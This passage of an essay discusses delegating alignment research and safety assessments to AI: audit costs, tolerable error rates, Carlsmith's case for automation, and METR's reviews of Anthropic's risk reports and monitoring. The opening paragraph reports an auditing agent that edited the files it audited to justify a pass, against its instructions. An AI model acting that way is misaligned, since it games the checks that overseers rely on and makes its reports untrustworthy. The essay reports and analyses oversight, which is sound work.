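The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, or about $220 at $100 an hour, and the auditing agent usually took less than 30 minutes for AI-written projects, so checking this kind of alignment research is affordable. But the agent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was auditing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its access to those files.

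### When one accepted error could be a catastrophe

A few dozen undetected errors in interpretability papers would waste some researchers' time, but a single one in the final safety assessment of a powerful model could do far more harm. Delegating the safety assessment therefore breaks even only at a lower error rate.

Suppose that approving a dangerous model does 10,000 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The ratio is invented, and some people would put it much higher. The next table gives the largest share of assessments that could be wrong before relying on them does more harm than good. It ignores the cost of checking and any false alarms. The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of assessments, all correct, needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than this limit.

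| Share of wrong assessments that a check catches | Largest tolerable share of wrong assessments | Error-free assessments needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 95% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 1% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 9% | About 30 |

No company has a record like that, because developers release only a few major models a year. They also couldn't easily find out which assessments were right, because a company can't safely put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does. The remaining option is to measure the catch rate, but measuring a catch rate of 99% takes hundreds of assessments that are known to be wrong, and nobody has those either. A rate measured on ordinary research errors could be much higher than the rate for errors in these assessments, especially if the agents that review an assessment share blind spots with the ones that wrote it.

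This is a strong argument against letting AI decide alone whether its successor is safe, but a much weaker one against letting AI do alignment research, because the loss from an error depends on how many other checks there are between the error and a decision to deploy. If an agent wrongly identifies a circuit, for example, the next experiment may expose the mistake, so the tolerable error rate might be the same as in any other computational field.

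The stage at which an error enters does not reliably predict how large the loss will be. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents will eventually design the metrics that other agents try to score well on. A flawed metric would skew all the research that relies on it, so people should check metrics as carefully as final assessments.

### The case for delegating anyway

Refusing to delegate has risks too. Carlsmith's main reason for automating alignment research is that AI may soon speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, and safety work would fall behind if it still depended on a small number of slow human researchers. The alternatives are to hope that alignment is easy, to hold back AI development for a long time, or to find a way to enhance human researchers. He doesn't rule any of these out, but he thinks it unwise to count on them.

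He also expects commercial incentives to help. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products need to know whether its work is good, so they will invest in better evaluation methods, some of which should carry over to alignment. He acknowledges that these methods may arrive too late.

Whether delegation makes deployment safer depends on what the company would do without it. Suppose the next model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, which people would find half the time working alone and 80% of the time with AI help. If the company would deploy the model in either case unless somebody found a flaw, AI help cuts the chance of deploying a dangerous model from 5% to 2%. But suppose the company would have waited without AI help because it knew too little. If the company instead deploys because of the AI research, that chance rises from zero to 2%.

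The argument from lack of time is therefore strongest for companies that would deploy anyway. For a company willing to wait, it matters more whether the extra evidence justifies the confidence it creates. Carlsmith concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he considers extra time extremely valuable even if automation succeeds.

### How much people still steer, and who checks the companies

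AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, but people are still involved in most of it. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure covers code in general, not alignment research. It also doesn't measure how much of the work people checked, since someone can tell an agent what to build without reading the result.

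Outside reviewers can supply some of the independence that a company's own checks lack. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

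That distinction matters for delegation because limited capability stops being a safeguard as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

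The review took far less work than the report it examined, and the reviewers still found a serious weakness in the report's argument. But they worked only from its internal version and couldn't test the underlying evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much more access for two further publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two organisations with much the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether models had reached a warning threshold.

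METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Although the reviewers had greater access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall.
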